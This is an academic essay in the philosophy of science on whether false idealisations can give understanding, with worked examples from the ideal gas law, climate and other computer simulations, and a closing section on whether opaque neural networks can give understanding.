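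Elgin also says that if calculations with PV = nRT match a gas's behaviour, we have reason to think that the forces between its molecules are negligible. This inference can fail. In a mole of carbon dioxide at 1,000 kelvin in a half-litre container, attraction between the molecules lowers the pressure by about 9 per cent, but their size raises it by about as much, so the law is still accurate. A physicist needs the van der Waals equation to find out that the two effects cancel.

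*Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* offers a milder reading of Elgin, on which the falsehoods are valuable only as a means of reaching partial truths contained in the models. On that reading, Elgin disagrees little with veritists. However, in *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) calls the factive view of understanding "unduly restrictive", referring to its restriction to true propositions.

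### Three conditions for understanding through a falsehood

Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, set out what a non-factivist has to show. There must be some false claim p and some object of understanding x that meet three conditions:

1. **Falsehood:** p is false.
2. **Provision:** accepting p provides understanding of x.
3. **Parity:** dropping p, or replacing it with something more accurate, would not give a better understanding of x.

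The third condition excludes falsehoods that are only steps towards something better. Copernicus's false claim that the planets move in circles gave astronomers some understanding of the planets, but it fails the condition because Kepler's more accurate ellipses gave them a better understanding. A non-factivist needs only a falsehood that gives as good an understanding as its more accurate rivals.

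Doyle and colleagues take x to be the ideal gas law and p to be the assumption that gas particles do not interact. This false assumption is used to derive the law but is not part of it. Participants in some earlier exchanges confused the two. Elgin had written as if the false assumptions were part of the law, and the philosopher Moti Mizrahi replied by defending the law's accuracy.

The derivation they use comes from statistical mechanics. It starts from a sum over every possible state of the gas,

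Z = Σ e^(−E/kT),

where E is the energy of the state and k is Boltzmann's constant. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with the volume V. If the particles do not interact, the position of one has no effect on the energy of the others. Doubling the volume then doubles the number of places for each of the N particles separately, so Z is proportional to V^N. This makes ln Z equal to N ln V plus terms that do not depend on volume. Its rate of change is N/V, so PV = NkT, which is another way of writing PV = nRT. If the particles do interact, Z does not split up like this, and the derivation stops at the first line.

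According to Doyle and colleagues, the false assumption makes the calculation easier, draws attention to what is irrelevant, helps to explain the law, and helps physicists to build other models. In their example of such a model, physicists treat the atoms of liquid helium as a gas of quantum particles that do not interact, although the real atoms interact strongly. The model predicts that many of the atoms will collect in a single quantum state when the temperature falls below a little over 3 kelvin. Real helium becomes a superfluid, which can flow without friction, at 2.17 kelvin.

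Doyle and colleagues add that a more accurate starting point does not yield this prediction. Computer simulations that include the forces between the atoms now do yield it, putting the change at about 2.2 kelvin. Still, the false assumption let physicists connect superfluidity with this quantum effect decades before anyone could run such a simulation.

A veritist could object that the assumption is close enough to the truth. The philosopher John Greco points out that we credit people with knowing that it is three o'clock when it is really 3:01. Doyle and colleagues reply that the gas has no counterpart to this one-minute error, since more than a few of its molecules interact. But energy is a fairly natural measure of how far the assumption is from the truth. In a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin and 24.9 litres, the energy of attraction between molecules is about 0.4 per cent of the energy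 they have from moving around, according to the van der Waals equation. At half a litre, the figure is 19 per cent. "The molecules hardly affect one another" is therefore a reasonable description of the thin gas, though not of the dense one. Whether a physicist would understand the law better by starting from this description instead is a question for the third condition.

### Keeping the truth requirement

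In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Kareem Khalifa loosens the requirement slightly, arguing for revising the received view of understanding without abandoning it. As Potochnik summarises the account, a person who understands something believes an approximately true explanation of it, and idealisations only help the person to reach that explanation. For example, someone might explain why a heated can burst by saying that faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often, and that the forces between molecules made little difference. This explanation is at least roughly true, and it doesn't contain the claim that there are no such forces.

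Khalifa needs a standard for how close to the truth an explanation must be, and it probably varies with the question, as Elgin's does. The remaining difference is that Khalifa applies the standard to the whole explanation, while Elgin also applies it to assumptions such as the absence of forces, given their role in a model.

Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, separates how a falsehood relates to a phenomenon from whether it is part of anyone's understanding of that phenomenon, and argues that it is not. Scientists work with the falsehood to extract truths, then use those truths to understand the phenomenon. For example, in one model, selection keeps the sickle-cell gene at 13 per cent in an infinite population. A geneticist can extract the truth that selection of this kind tends to keep the gene near that level in large populations. On Lawler's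 view, the content of the geneticist's understanding includes this truth but not the infinite population, just as an astronomer's knowledge of Saturn does not include the telescope used to observe it.

*Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation* similarly distinguishes a model that is itself an explanation from a model that leads scientists to one. It argues that the cases philosophers have offered as the first kind are all the second, so they are no evidence against a truth requirement.

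Lawler's account depends on scientists knowing which truths to extract. The assumption of an infinite population also implies that no gene ever disappears by chance, which is false of every village. Nothing in the model distinguishes the good inference from the bad one. To tell them apart, a geneticist has to know how large the effects of chance are, either from a model of finite populations or from observation.

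Christopher Pincock defends the stricter claim that explanation requires truth. According to Potochnik, Pincock requires a genuine explanation to consist of true propositions suitably related to the target. Scientists may also say false things when explaining, but these serve other purposes, such as telling readers how to interpret a model. Often a false claim is an over-specific version of a true one. For example, an oceanographer who cites the Moon's gravitational force can instead claim only that the tides depend on the Moon's mass and position, which is true whether or not there is such a force.

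Veritists also have to account for the history of science, because Elgin argues that false theories, like false assumptions, can improve understanding. *The truth about better understanding?* argues that a strictly factive theory can account for both. For instance, a veritist can attribute the improvement Copernicus made to his true claim that the planets go round the Sun, and treat his circular orbits as a mistake that Kepler later corrected.

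### Is the falsehood only convenient?

Sullivan and Khalifa ask whether idealisations have epistemic value (value for gaining knowledge, understanding and the like) because of the understanding they provide. Khalifa, who co-wrote *Non-Factive Understanding*, assumed there that easier calculation and clearer emphasis have epistemic value, but now rejects that assumption. Sullivan and Khalifa argue in three steps, which they call downplaying, de-idealising and demythologising.

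On a modest account, the false assumption that molecules exert no forces makes the gas law easier to derive and makes it easier to notice that those forces are irrelevant.

The second step is to get the same insight from something more accurate. Physicists can derive an equation called the virial expansion without assuming that the forces are zero:

PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

If V in the terms on the right is the volume per mole, then B depends on the forces between pairs of molecules, C on groups of three, and so on. Adding terms makes the equation as accurate as anyone likes, provided the gas is not too dense. For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, measurements give a B of about −0.12 litres per mole (the van der Waals equation gives −0.10) and a C of about 0.005 in the corresponding units. The terms then change the pressure by these amounts:

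| Litres per mole | Pairs (B/V) | Groups of three (C/V²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −24% | +2% |
| 24.9 | −0.5% | +0.0008% |
| 249 | −0.05% | +0.000008% |

As the gas gets thinner, the terms for the forces between molecules shrink and the ideal gas law remains. A physicist can therefore learn that these forces are irrelevant without assuming that they do not exist.

The third step is to identify which part of the idealisation made it succeed. If the terms for the forces had stayed large in thin gases, physicists who relied on the assumption would have dismissed something important. They reached a truth only because the assumption agreed closely with the more accurate derivation.

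Doyle and colleagues had already considered the virial expansion and gave two reasons for thinking it does not help the veritist. One is that deriving the ideal gas law from the expansion requires another idealisation, in which the volume and the number of particles go to infinity while the density stays fixed. They seem to be mistaken about what makes the terms shrink. B/V shrinks when the gas becomes thinner, not when it becomes larger at the same density. Physicists do use an infinite limit in deriving the expansion itself, to remove small effects of the walls, but on Norton's distinction they can treat this as a limit of properties, without describing an infinite gas.

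Their other reason is that each derivation has its own strengths. They say the expansion shows more clearly *why* the forces are irrelevant, while the idealised derivation is simpler and shows more clearly *that* they are. The idealised derivation is simpler, but it shows that the forces are irrelevant only to someone who also knows that real gases obey the law. Even that knowledge isn't enough, because the carbon dioxide at 1,000 kelvin obeys the law even though the forces matter. The expansion therefore looks better for this insight.

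The three steps work less well for Modigliani and Miller's theorem about company debt. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that economists have used statistical methods, without assuming perfect markets, to find that debt affects a company's value. But the theorem also explains why debt would not matter in an ideal market, and it gives economists a list of conditions to examine. A correlation between debt and value does neither. The veritist's better reply is that the theorem is a true conditional statement about what would happen if its conditions held. Sullivan and Khalifa say something similar about models that show only what is possible. For example, it can be true that mild preferences could segregate a city even if they have never done so.

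### Banishing Einstein from a gas

The fact that an idealisation is convenient does not by itself show that it lacks epistemic value, because convenience can determine whether someone finds a truth or misses it. Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that their opponents assume that accepting a claim has epistemic value if the person would have been less likely to gain some knowledge or understanding without accepting it.

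Sullivan and Khalifa object to this principle by imagining people who cannot see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases until they accept that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein. The principle implies that this silly story has epistemic value. They prefer to say that accepting a claim has such value if the claim is approximately true and has epistemically valuable consequences, and the Einstein story is not approximately true.

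The example is a good objection to the first principle, but it does not establish the second. As Sullivan and Khalifa state it, the second principle gives one way for a claim to have value, so it excludes the story only if there is no other way. Proofs by contradiction suggest that there is another way. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, mathematicians suppose that it is a fraction in its lowest terms, and show that the top and bottom would then both be even, so the fraction could be reduced further. The supposition contradicts itself, so it is not even approximately true. Yet it is hard to deny that making it helps people gain knowledge.

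A veritist can correctly reply that the mathematicians again learn a true conditional, which supports Lawler's claim about the content of understanding. But they discover the conditional by reasoning from the false supposition, so the supposition still has value as a means. Sullivan and Khalifa consider limiting the first principle to responsible inquirers, but object that it would be odd for responsible people to knowingly make unsound inferences. Yet nobody thinks mathematicians are irresponsible when they use a proof by contradiction, which involves reasoning from a premise they know to be false.

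The story about Einstein is flawed because it would work equally well for anything. The same people could imagine that the particles had banished temperature, and would conclude that temperature doesn't affect gases either. Physicists who left temperature out of their derivation would get a law that disagreed with their measurements. A better principle might be that a false assumption has epistemic value when it belongs to a method that tends to lead to truths and would probably expose the assumption if its falsity mattered. The ideal gas meets this standard, at least when physicists compare it with real gases under a range of conditions, but the Einstein story does not.

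Sullivan and Khalifa could accept this and credit the value to the comparisons instead of the assumption. In any case, they conclude only that existing accounts have not shown that falsehoods get epistemic value from the understanding they provide, and that the burden of proof is on those who think they do.

### Potochnik's case for abandoning veritism

Potochnik puts the burden of proof on the other side. *Abandoning Veritism* does not argue that veritism is impossible to maintain, but that it leaves three facts about science unexplained:

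- Scientists keep using idealised explanations when they have more accurate ones. Evolutionary ecologists, for example, still build game-theory models although they could represent the inheritance of traits more accurately.
- Several explanations of the same thing exist side by side. One biologist wants to know how cooperation benefits the animals, and another wants to know how the genes for it spread.
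- Explanations reflect the interests of the people who seek them. In North America, mountain bluebirds settle in areas after a wildfire, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. Biologists can ask why western bluebirds move in, why some of them stay where they were, or why they are so aggressive, and each question calls for different simplifications.

Potochnik argues that veritism seems to make the first practice illegitimate, because even veritists who allow some departure from the truth should want it to be as small as possible. But an explanation can be true without including as much truth as possible, just as a witness can avoid saying anything false without describing every minute of the day. Veritists can explain the first fact by convenience, as Sullivan and Khalifa do, and the other two by pointing out that different questions have different true answers.

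Potochnik has a stronger argument against the idea that idealisations merely prepare the way for an explanation. A biologist who models cooperation must assume something about inheritance, and usually assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success. This is false of real animals, but Potochnik thinks it misrepresents them informatively, because it conveys that the way they actually inherit traits does not stop them from fitting the pattern. The false assumption therefore contributes to the content of the explanation.

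But the veritist can replace this assumption without adding genetic details that would hide the pattern. The biologist can assume only that more successful strategies tend to become more common, whatever the genetics. This is less specific than the false assumption, applies to just as many species, and may well be true of vampire bats. It is also enough to show that tit-for-tat can resist newcomers, because that result depends only on which strategy scores higher. To calculate how *fast* a strategy spreads, the biologist needs an exact rule, and any simple rule will be false, so the veritist can only make a claim about approximate speeds.

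Currie argues that idealised models are true of causal patterns, and also questions whether biologists who assume an infinite population are claiming that anything is infinite. The biologists may only mean that natural selection makes favourable traits spread until every member of a population has them.

Potochnik denies that truth about patterns rescues veritism, because veritism is a view about explanations of phenomena. The claim that gas particles do not interact is true of an ideal gas but false of any real gas. Potochnik adds that philosophers who focus immediately on the truth that a model preserves will overlook why the idealisation was useful.

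The first part of this answer is right about the assumption itself, but not about the claim that a real gas fits the pattern, because that claim can be true. The second part is good advice that a veritist can follow. Lawler, for one, holds that falsehoods can have epistemic value because of the specific falsehoods they are.

### Which disagreements are about words

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as part of an explanation. Many good explanations contain falsehoods, as Potochnik says, if every assumption that scientists use to work something out is included, but most of those falsehoods are left out, as Lawler and Pincock say, if an explanation includes only what scientists are prepared to assert at the end. Two physicists could describe the derivation of the gas law in these different ways and still agree about how every gas behaves and about every calculation.

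The word "veritism" also has two meanings. Doyle and colleagues use it for the view that only true belief has fundamental value in inquiry. They think this is compatible with their non-factivism, because a falsehood can provide understanding and be valuable as a means to true beliefs. Someone can therefore be a veritist about what makes inquiry worthwhile but not about what understanding consists of.

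The third condition of Doyle and colleagues concerns a substantive question, whether people always understand something better when they replace a false assumption with a more accurate one. The answer may depend on the person. A teacher could give one class the idealised derivation of the gas law and another the virial expansion, then ask both about gases they had not studied. The first class might do better on thin gases and the second on dense ones. Currie thinks understanding is partly know-how of this kind, the ability to apply a model to new cases. An ability is not true or false, so a truth requirement could cover only the rest of a person's understanding.

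Another substantive question is whether every useful idealisation has a more accurate counterpart. The virial expansion is a more accurate counterpart to the ideal gas law, but nobody has an equally good replacement for the model of the diving eiders. Veritists can still say that biologists extract truths from the eider model, but they have less basis for identifying them.

Taylor (2023) says in *Afactivism about understanding cognition* that cognitive scientists do not even agree on how to describe the content of their explanations. Taylor proposes accepting, for now, that the truth of an explanation of cognition is irrelevant to whether it provides understanding. This goes much further than Elgin or Potochnik, who both require some accuracy. The evidence doesn't seem to support it, because uncertainty about what an explanation claims is a reason to be unsure whether it provides understanding,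 but no reason to think its truth is irrelevant.

Finally, a more accurate derivation may be too long or complicated for anyone to follow. Sullivan and Khalifa distinguish a model's legibility (how easily people can understand the model itself) from its capacity to provide understanding of a phenomenon. A crackpot theory can be legible without providing such understanding, and they think philosophers who praise idealisations often confuse the two. But they allow that scientists may be able to understand a phenomenon through a model only if they find the model legible. If so, an accurate derivation that no scientist can follow does not give scientists understanding.

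## Computer simulations

Computers now carry out many derivations that are too long for any scientist to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Some simulations, such as Schelling's board, follow rules for individual agents. Others start from equations that scientists trust but cannot solve with pencil and paper.

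Meteorologists had such equations decades before they had computers. In 1904 Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of motion and heat. Parker, in *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate*, recounts that Lewis Fry Richardson later spent more than a month calculating a six-hour forecast for one small region by hand and got a wildly unrealistic result.

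### From equations to pictures

The equations for the atmosphere idealise air by treating it as a continuous fluid rather than as molecules. They also describe the air at every point and every instant, which is more than a computer can store. Programmers therefore replace them with equations for a grid of points and a series of time steps. This replacement, called discretisation, adds another false assumption. In the simplest version, the program assumes that the rate of change is constant during each time step.

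Norton's falling body, whose speed v changes at the rate g − kv, shows the effect on a small scale. A simple program updates the speed by the rule

v(new) = v + (g − kv)Δt,

where Δt is the length of a step. If k is 0.1 per second and the body starts from rest, its exact speed after ten seconds is 61.9 metres per second. The program gives 63.8 with one-second steps and 62.1 with steps of a tenth of a second. With 25-second steps, it gives 245, then −122, then 429 metres per second, although the real speed would never exceed 98. Each step overcorrects the previous error and makes it half as large again. The errors die away only if the steps are shorter than 20 seconds.

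Finer grids are more accurate but expensive. Halving the time step and the distance between points in all three directions multiplies the work by 16. Global climate models typically have grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, while many clouds are less than a kilometre across. Modellers replace such small processes with stand-in formulas, called parametrisations, which estimate their overall effect from the averages in each cell. One common formula for the share of a cell covered by cloud is

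C = 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H₀)),

where H is the cell's average relative humidity and H₀ is the average humidity at which clouds start to form somewhere in the cell. If H₀ is 0.8 and H is 0.9, clouds cover 29 per cent of the cell. The formula gives the same cloud cover to any two cells with the same average humidity, which is false of real skies.

Modellers cannot measure H₀ directly, because real clouds do not start to form at one fixed average humidity. They set such numbers partly by tuning, which means running the model, comparing the output with observations and adjusting the numbers. Raising H₀ to 0.85 would cut the cloud cover in this cell from 29 to 18 per cent. According to Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, choices in one part of a model affect choices in other parts, so modellers can lose track of which assumption produced which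 result. A wrong value can also fit the data by offsetting an error elsewhere, much as the two errors in the ideal gas law cancel in carbon dioxide at 1,000 kelvin.

The code introduces rounding errors and sometimes mistakes, like the one that removed most of the segregation from Bruch and Mare's simulated city. Even a correct program can give different results on different machines. Scientists then turn the huge collection of numbers it produces into pictures, in colours they choose. They often make these pictures look like the output of an instrument, so viewers can easily mistake a calculation for a measurement.

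### Arakawa's conserved energy

Modellers make some false assumptions only to stop a simulation from breaking down. In 1955 Norman Phillips simulated the circulation of the whole atmosphere using six basic equations and reproduced its main wind patterns. Experts had thought the atmosphere too complex for this. But after about four weeks of simulated time, the patterns broke down into chaos.

Phillips later traced this kind of breakdown to the grid. If the grid points are 100 kilometres apart, a wave 150 kilometres long can have the same values at every point as a wave 300 kilometres long. When simulated waves interact and produce a wave too short for the grid, the program treats it as a longer one. Energy then builds up where it should not, and shorter time steps do not prevent this.

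Küppers and Lenhard (2005), in *Validation of Simulation*, describe how Akio Arakawa, a meteorologist in Los Angeles, stopped the winds in simulations of the atmosphere from running out of control. Most researchers tried to smooth away the errors that caused this. Arakawa instead rewrote the part of the equations that describes how the wind carries swirling air along, so that this part could not change the total kinetic energy on the grid. The real atmosphere does not conserve kinetic energy, because friction constantly turns it into heat, and Arakawa remembered colleagues asking, "Why require conservation while nature does not conserve?" In a later comparison of three models, only Arakawa's behaved as irregularly as real weather, because the other two needed heavy smoothing.

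Küppers and Lenhard conclude that imitating the phenomena matters more than solving the equations, and that Arakawa's simulation did not have to approach a solution as the grid got finer. This seems to go too far. Arakawa designed the method for two-dimensional flow, and the exact equations for that flow conserve kinetic energy when there is no friction. Ordinary discretisation loses this property, but Arakawa's method keeps it. His method also approaches the original equations as the grid gets finer, and modellers can add friction as a separate term. The assumption that kinetic energy is conserved is therefore false of the atmosphere but true of the frictionless equations that Arakawa was translating into code.

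Another of their examples supports the conclusion better. A strong shock wave in air is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, far thinner than a practical grid cell. The mathematician John von Neumann gave simulated air an artificial viscosity, or stickiness, that spreads the shock over several cells. Real air has no such viscosity, but the simulated shock still travels at the right speed.

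### Why knowing the equations is not enough

Someone could know all the assumptions behind a simulation and still be unable to say why it gave a particular result. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all the parts of it that matter for knowledge, such as the steps that justify the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all these parts, given their nature. Most simulations are essentially opaque to humans. An ordinary computer can carry out a billion steps in about a second, but a person checking one step per second would need about 32 years to check them all.

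Humphreys was replying to the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who argued that simulations raise few new philosophical problems. They compared an ordinary pendulum with a double pendulum, whose equations need a computer to solve, and pointed out that the terms in the equations mean the same kind of thing in both cases. Humphreys answered that scientists also have to get from the equations to a result, and that people can follow this process when they have a formula for the solution but not when they have only a simulation.

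Jebeile (2018) argues in *Explaining with Simulations* that even someone who followed every step of a simulation would meet a great deal of "explanatory noise", meaning details that the calculation needs but that have nothing to do with why the phenomenon occurs. An example is an instruction to repeat a loop until some condition holds. Climate models also contain improvised code, as well as design choices that different people made at different times and that nobody can now fully justify.

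Jebeile thinks that pictures can help, and gives the example of water flowing past a cylinder. When the water moves slowly, the flow behind the cylinder is steady. Above about 5 millimetres per second, for a cylinder 1 centimetre across, swirls break away from alternate sides. Hardly anyone could find the swirls in a table of velocities, but a good picture makes them obvious and leaves out most of the other detail.

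Even a perfect simulation of an event can leave people asking why it happened. Parker quotes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who imagined a perfect simulation of a hurricane. A person who asks why the hurricane formed may not be satisfied to hear that the laws of physics required it, because everyone knew that before the program ran. The simulation comes close to an ideal explanation on Hempel's account, but on Woodward's a single run explains little, because it does not show what would have happened under other conditions. Beisbart (2021) proposes a broader definition of opacity to cover such cases, in which a method is opaque if it tends to resist knowledge and understanding.

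*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that simulations of the gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque in Humphreys's sense. But it notes that people can have good reason to trust a method without understanding how it works, as they do with microscopes. Astronomers who test a simulation on cases with known answers gain a reason to believe its output, but they may still not know why the gas behaves as it does.

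### Taking a simulation apart

Scientists can run a simulation again with one thing changed, which they can't do with the real atmosphere. Parker's main example is the warming of the late twentieth century. When climate scientists ran their models with only natural influences, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun's output, the simulated planet did not warm as the real one did. When they added greenhouse gases and other human influences, the simulated temperatures roughly matched the observed ones.

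Parker says that the second result is evidence that the influences in the model are *sufficient* for the warming, provided the model represents them and the climate well enough. To show that the human influences are *necessary*, scientists must also have identified every plausible natural cause, and some critics deny that they have. The match is also less impressive if modellers tuned the model to fit the same temperatures. However, the Sun's output hardly rose after 1950 and large eruptions cooled the planet, so tuning the model to be more sensitive would not make these natural influences produce the observed warming.

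Simulations also let scientists study things that are hard to observe. Measuring the air inside a severe thunderstorm is dangerous and gives only scattered readings, while a simulation gives values at every grid point. In the 1980s, meteorologists used simulated storms to work out why some severe storms move to the right of the surrounding wind. Parker reports that the meteorologists treated such explanations as provisional until they had better observations of real storms.

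Varying a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, shows which of them affect the result. But many combinations may fit the data equally well. If measurements show only that the product of two reaction rates is 6, then rates of 2 and 3 fit as well as 1 and 6. Researchers can still predict anything that depends only on the product, but they don't know either rate.

In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) compared two models of the cell division cycle in frog embryos. The detailed model has five variables and 13 free parameters (numbers that biologists must estimate from data). The simpler model replaces a chain of three interacting proteins with a measured response curve, which leaves two variables and three free parameters. Both produce nearly the same cycle. The researchers then asked how fast the cell could make and destroy the protein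 cyclin B if the cycle lasts about 40 minutes. The detailed model allowed a wider range of answers because changes in its internal rates could compensate for different rates of making and destroying cyclin B.

The simpler model shows that a switch-like response, together with the production and destruction of cyclin B, is enough to produce the cycle. Explaining why the response is switch-like requires the detailed model. Gelens and colleagues also point out that simpler models are not automatically better constrained. The measurement that helps constrain this one could also constrain the detailed model.

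The number of parts in a simulation matters less for understanding than the number of unknown parameters. Some simulations of a cell's internal skeleton contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins that follow a few simple rules. Biologists can explore these rules systematically, for example by testing whether star-shaped structures still form when passive links replace the motors. By contrast, simulations of whole bacteria, such as a 2012 model of *Mycoplasma genitalium* and a 2026 model of a cell with a minimal set of genes, have too many uncertain parameters to explore fully. Biologists have taken many of the values from other organisms or from experiments under different conditions. Gelens and colleagues think that biologists have not yet analysed such simulations enough, not that the simulations are incapable of giving understanding.

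### A ladder of climate models

Lorenz thought that we would learn no more about the importance of mountains or water vapour from studying a complete simulation of the atmosphere than from studying the atmosphere itself. Parker describes the alternative of starting with a very simple model and adding one factor at a time.

The simplest climate model balances the energy the Earth absorbs against the energy it radiates. Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. The Earth intercepts this light as a disc, but its surface has four times the area of the disc, so the average is 340 watts per square metre. About 30 per cent is reflected, which leaves 238. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in these units. Without an atmosphere that absorbs heat, the balance is

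σT⁴ = 238,

which gives T = 255 kelvin, or −18 °C.

Now add one layer of air that lets all sunlight through and absorbs all the infrared radiation from the ground. Only the layer radiates to space, so it must give off 238 watts per square metre upwards, and it gives off the same amount downwards. The ground therefore receives 238 from the Sun and 238 from the layer:

σT⁴ = 476.

This gives T = 303 kelvin, or 30 °C. The real average is about 288 kelvin. If the layer absorbs only a share a of the infrared, the balance becomes

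σT⁴ = 238 × 2/(2 − a),

and an a of 0.78 gives the right temperature. That number is itself the product of tuning, since it was chosen to fit.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air at first reduces the heat escaping to space by about 4 watts per square metre, which in this model corresponds to raising a from 0.78 to 0.80. The ground then warms by 1.2 kelvin. In the next model, a can depend on temperature, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which also absorbs infrared. If each kelvin of warming adds another 0.0085 to a, the first 1.2 kelvin causes a further 0.6, which causes a further 0.3, and so on, for a total of 2.4. Anyone who follows the calculation can see that water vapour amplifies the warming and why the warming does not continue for ever.

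Unlike a model with a single temperature, a full climate model includes winds, rain, oceans, seasons and geography, so it can show that the Arctic warms more than the tropics. It also allows clouds to change as the planet warms. Recent models give a long-term warming of between about 2 and 5.5 kelvin for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and differences in how they treat clouds account for much of this range. The final temperature does not show how much of the warming came from clouds, or which tuned parameter was responsible, so scientists have to run the model again with the clouds held fixed to find out.

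Held (2005), in *The Gap Between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, asks how climate science should develop as computers become more powerful. According to Parker, Held wants scientists to study simple climate models as thoroughly as biologists study the bacterium *E. coli*, but most of the effort in recent decades has gone into making the largest models more detailed. Even thorough study of simpler models may not be enough to understand the largest ones. Gramelsberger and colleagues warn that the parts of a large model become less separate as modellers adjust them to one another, so someone who understands each part may still not understand the whole.

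### Landman's gold wire

Johannes Lenhard thinks that simulations can give a different kind of understanding, which does not require anyone to follow how the model produces its results. His paper *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2005) describes how the physicist Uzi Landman's team simulated, atom by atom, a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when the team pulled the tip away, the gold stretched into a wire about a nanometre thick. The result amazed Landman, although the simulation used well-known laws. Some years later, experiments with atomic force microscopes confirmed it.

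The physicist Paul Dirac said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solutions were like without solving it, which is close to de Regt's test for an intelligible theory. Landman could not have done this for the gold. But Lenhard argues that by changing a simulation and watching the results, scientists can get a feel for how it behaves and learn to control the phenomenon. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding. In another of Landman's simulations, a lubricant trapped between two sliding surfaces formed ordered layers, and friction increased. When the team repeatedly widened and narrowed the gap, the layers became disordered and friction fell.

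Lenhard contrasts such control with explanation based on theory, but the lubricant example also contains an explanation. It answers a what-if question, as Woodward requires, and the pictures suggest that the answer is correct because disordered molecules slide past one another more easily. But the team learned this about the simulated lubricant, and only experiments can show whether engineers could use it to control a real one.

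### Feeling that one understands

The feeling for a model that Lenhard describes may also be misleading. In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, Kuorikoski (2009) argues that people who judge what simulations contribute often confuse the sense of understanding with understanding itself. A realistic film of a storm can make viewers feel that they understand the storm, even if they could not say what would weaken it. Kuorikoski wants to replace appeals to this feeling with explicit criteria for what is relevant to an explanation.

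In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Petri Ylikoski argues that scientists, like other people, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is. He draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and others, in which people rated how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out an explanation, they gave themselves lower ratings.

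A similar test would work for simulations. Before changing a parameter or switching off a process, modellers could write down what they expect to happen and why. If they are usually right, even about kinds of changes they have not tried before, they have more than a feeling of understanding. The test would also show whether the pragmatic understanding Lenhard describes extends beyond the cases from which people acquired it.

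Perhaps no single modeller could pass such a test for a whole climate model. Imbert (2017), in *Simulations, Explanation, Understanding*, suggests that simulations may fail to give individuals understanding because they are not activities on a human scale. A team might still pass the test together, with one member predicting the effect of a change in the oceans and another the effect of a change in the clouds. But the team can divide the work this way only because programmers wrote separate parts for oceans and clouds, and weather models learned from data may not have such parts.

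## Machine-learned models as sources of understanding

The people who write a climate simulation decide what goes into it, even if none of them can follow everything it does. In machine learning, people instead choose a very flexible formula and have a computer adjust its numbers until it fits a set of data. Most of the debate about whether such models give understanding is about one kind of formula, the neural network.

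### Fitting a network to data

A neural network turns some numbers into others, such as the colours of the pixels in a photograph of a mole into a probability that the mole is cancerous. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and one more adjustable number, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The weights are random at first. In training, the computer compares the network's outputs for known examples with the right answers, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds of training, the modellers test the network on new examples. A deep neural network, which has many layers, can have hundreds of millions of weights.

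If the units replace negative totals with zero, the network's output is a curve or surface made of flat pieces, as Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Suppose someone measures how far a dropped ball has fallen at various times during the first three seconds. A network with two units could fit the data like this, with d in metres and t in seconds:

d = 7.35 × max(0, t) + 14.7 × max(0, t − 1.5).

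For the first three seconds, the model's prediction stays within 2.8 metres of the formula for a fall without air resistance, d = gt²/2. At six seconds it predicts 110 metres, while the formula gives 176. With ten units, the error in the first three seconds can be kept to 11 centimetres or less, but the prediction for six seconds would still be nearly 50 metres short.

Physicists who write d = gt²/2 for a falling ball deliberately ignore the air, and g represents the acceleration due to gravity. A small neural network might instead fit three seconds of the fall with d = 7.35t + 14.7 max(0, t − 1.5). Nobody decided that the ball's speed should jump after 1.5 seconds, and the numbers 7.35 and 14.7 depend on both the strength of gravity and the length of the experiment. In a large network, it is usually much harder to say what a weight represents, if it represents anything. *Epistemic Control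 and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary scientific models, in which most variables and parameters each represent something in the phenomenon. According to *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), some philosophers have concluded that networks are suitable only for prediction.

### Sullivan's argument

Emily Sullivan, who argued jointly with Khalifa that idealisations are mostly a convenience, disagrees. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that people can use an opaque model to understand a phenomenon, provided they have enough evidence connecting the two.

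The argument begins with cases in which a model's opacity does not prevent understanding. A climate model might need to calculate factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program keeps a running product as it multiplies. Another expands 7! into 7 × 6!, then 7 × 6 × 5!, and so on, and multiplies only at the end. Both get 5,040, and a scientist who wants to understand the climate does not need to know which one the computer uses. Similarly, people can learn the same thing about segregation from Schelling's model whether they run it on a computer or with coins on a chessboard.

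Sullivan accepts that people learn little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. Someone who knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones could not use it to connect segregation with preferences. But modellers also know how they trained and tested a neural network, and they have indirect ways of finding out roughly which input features affected its output.

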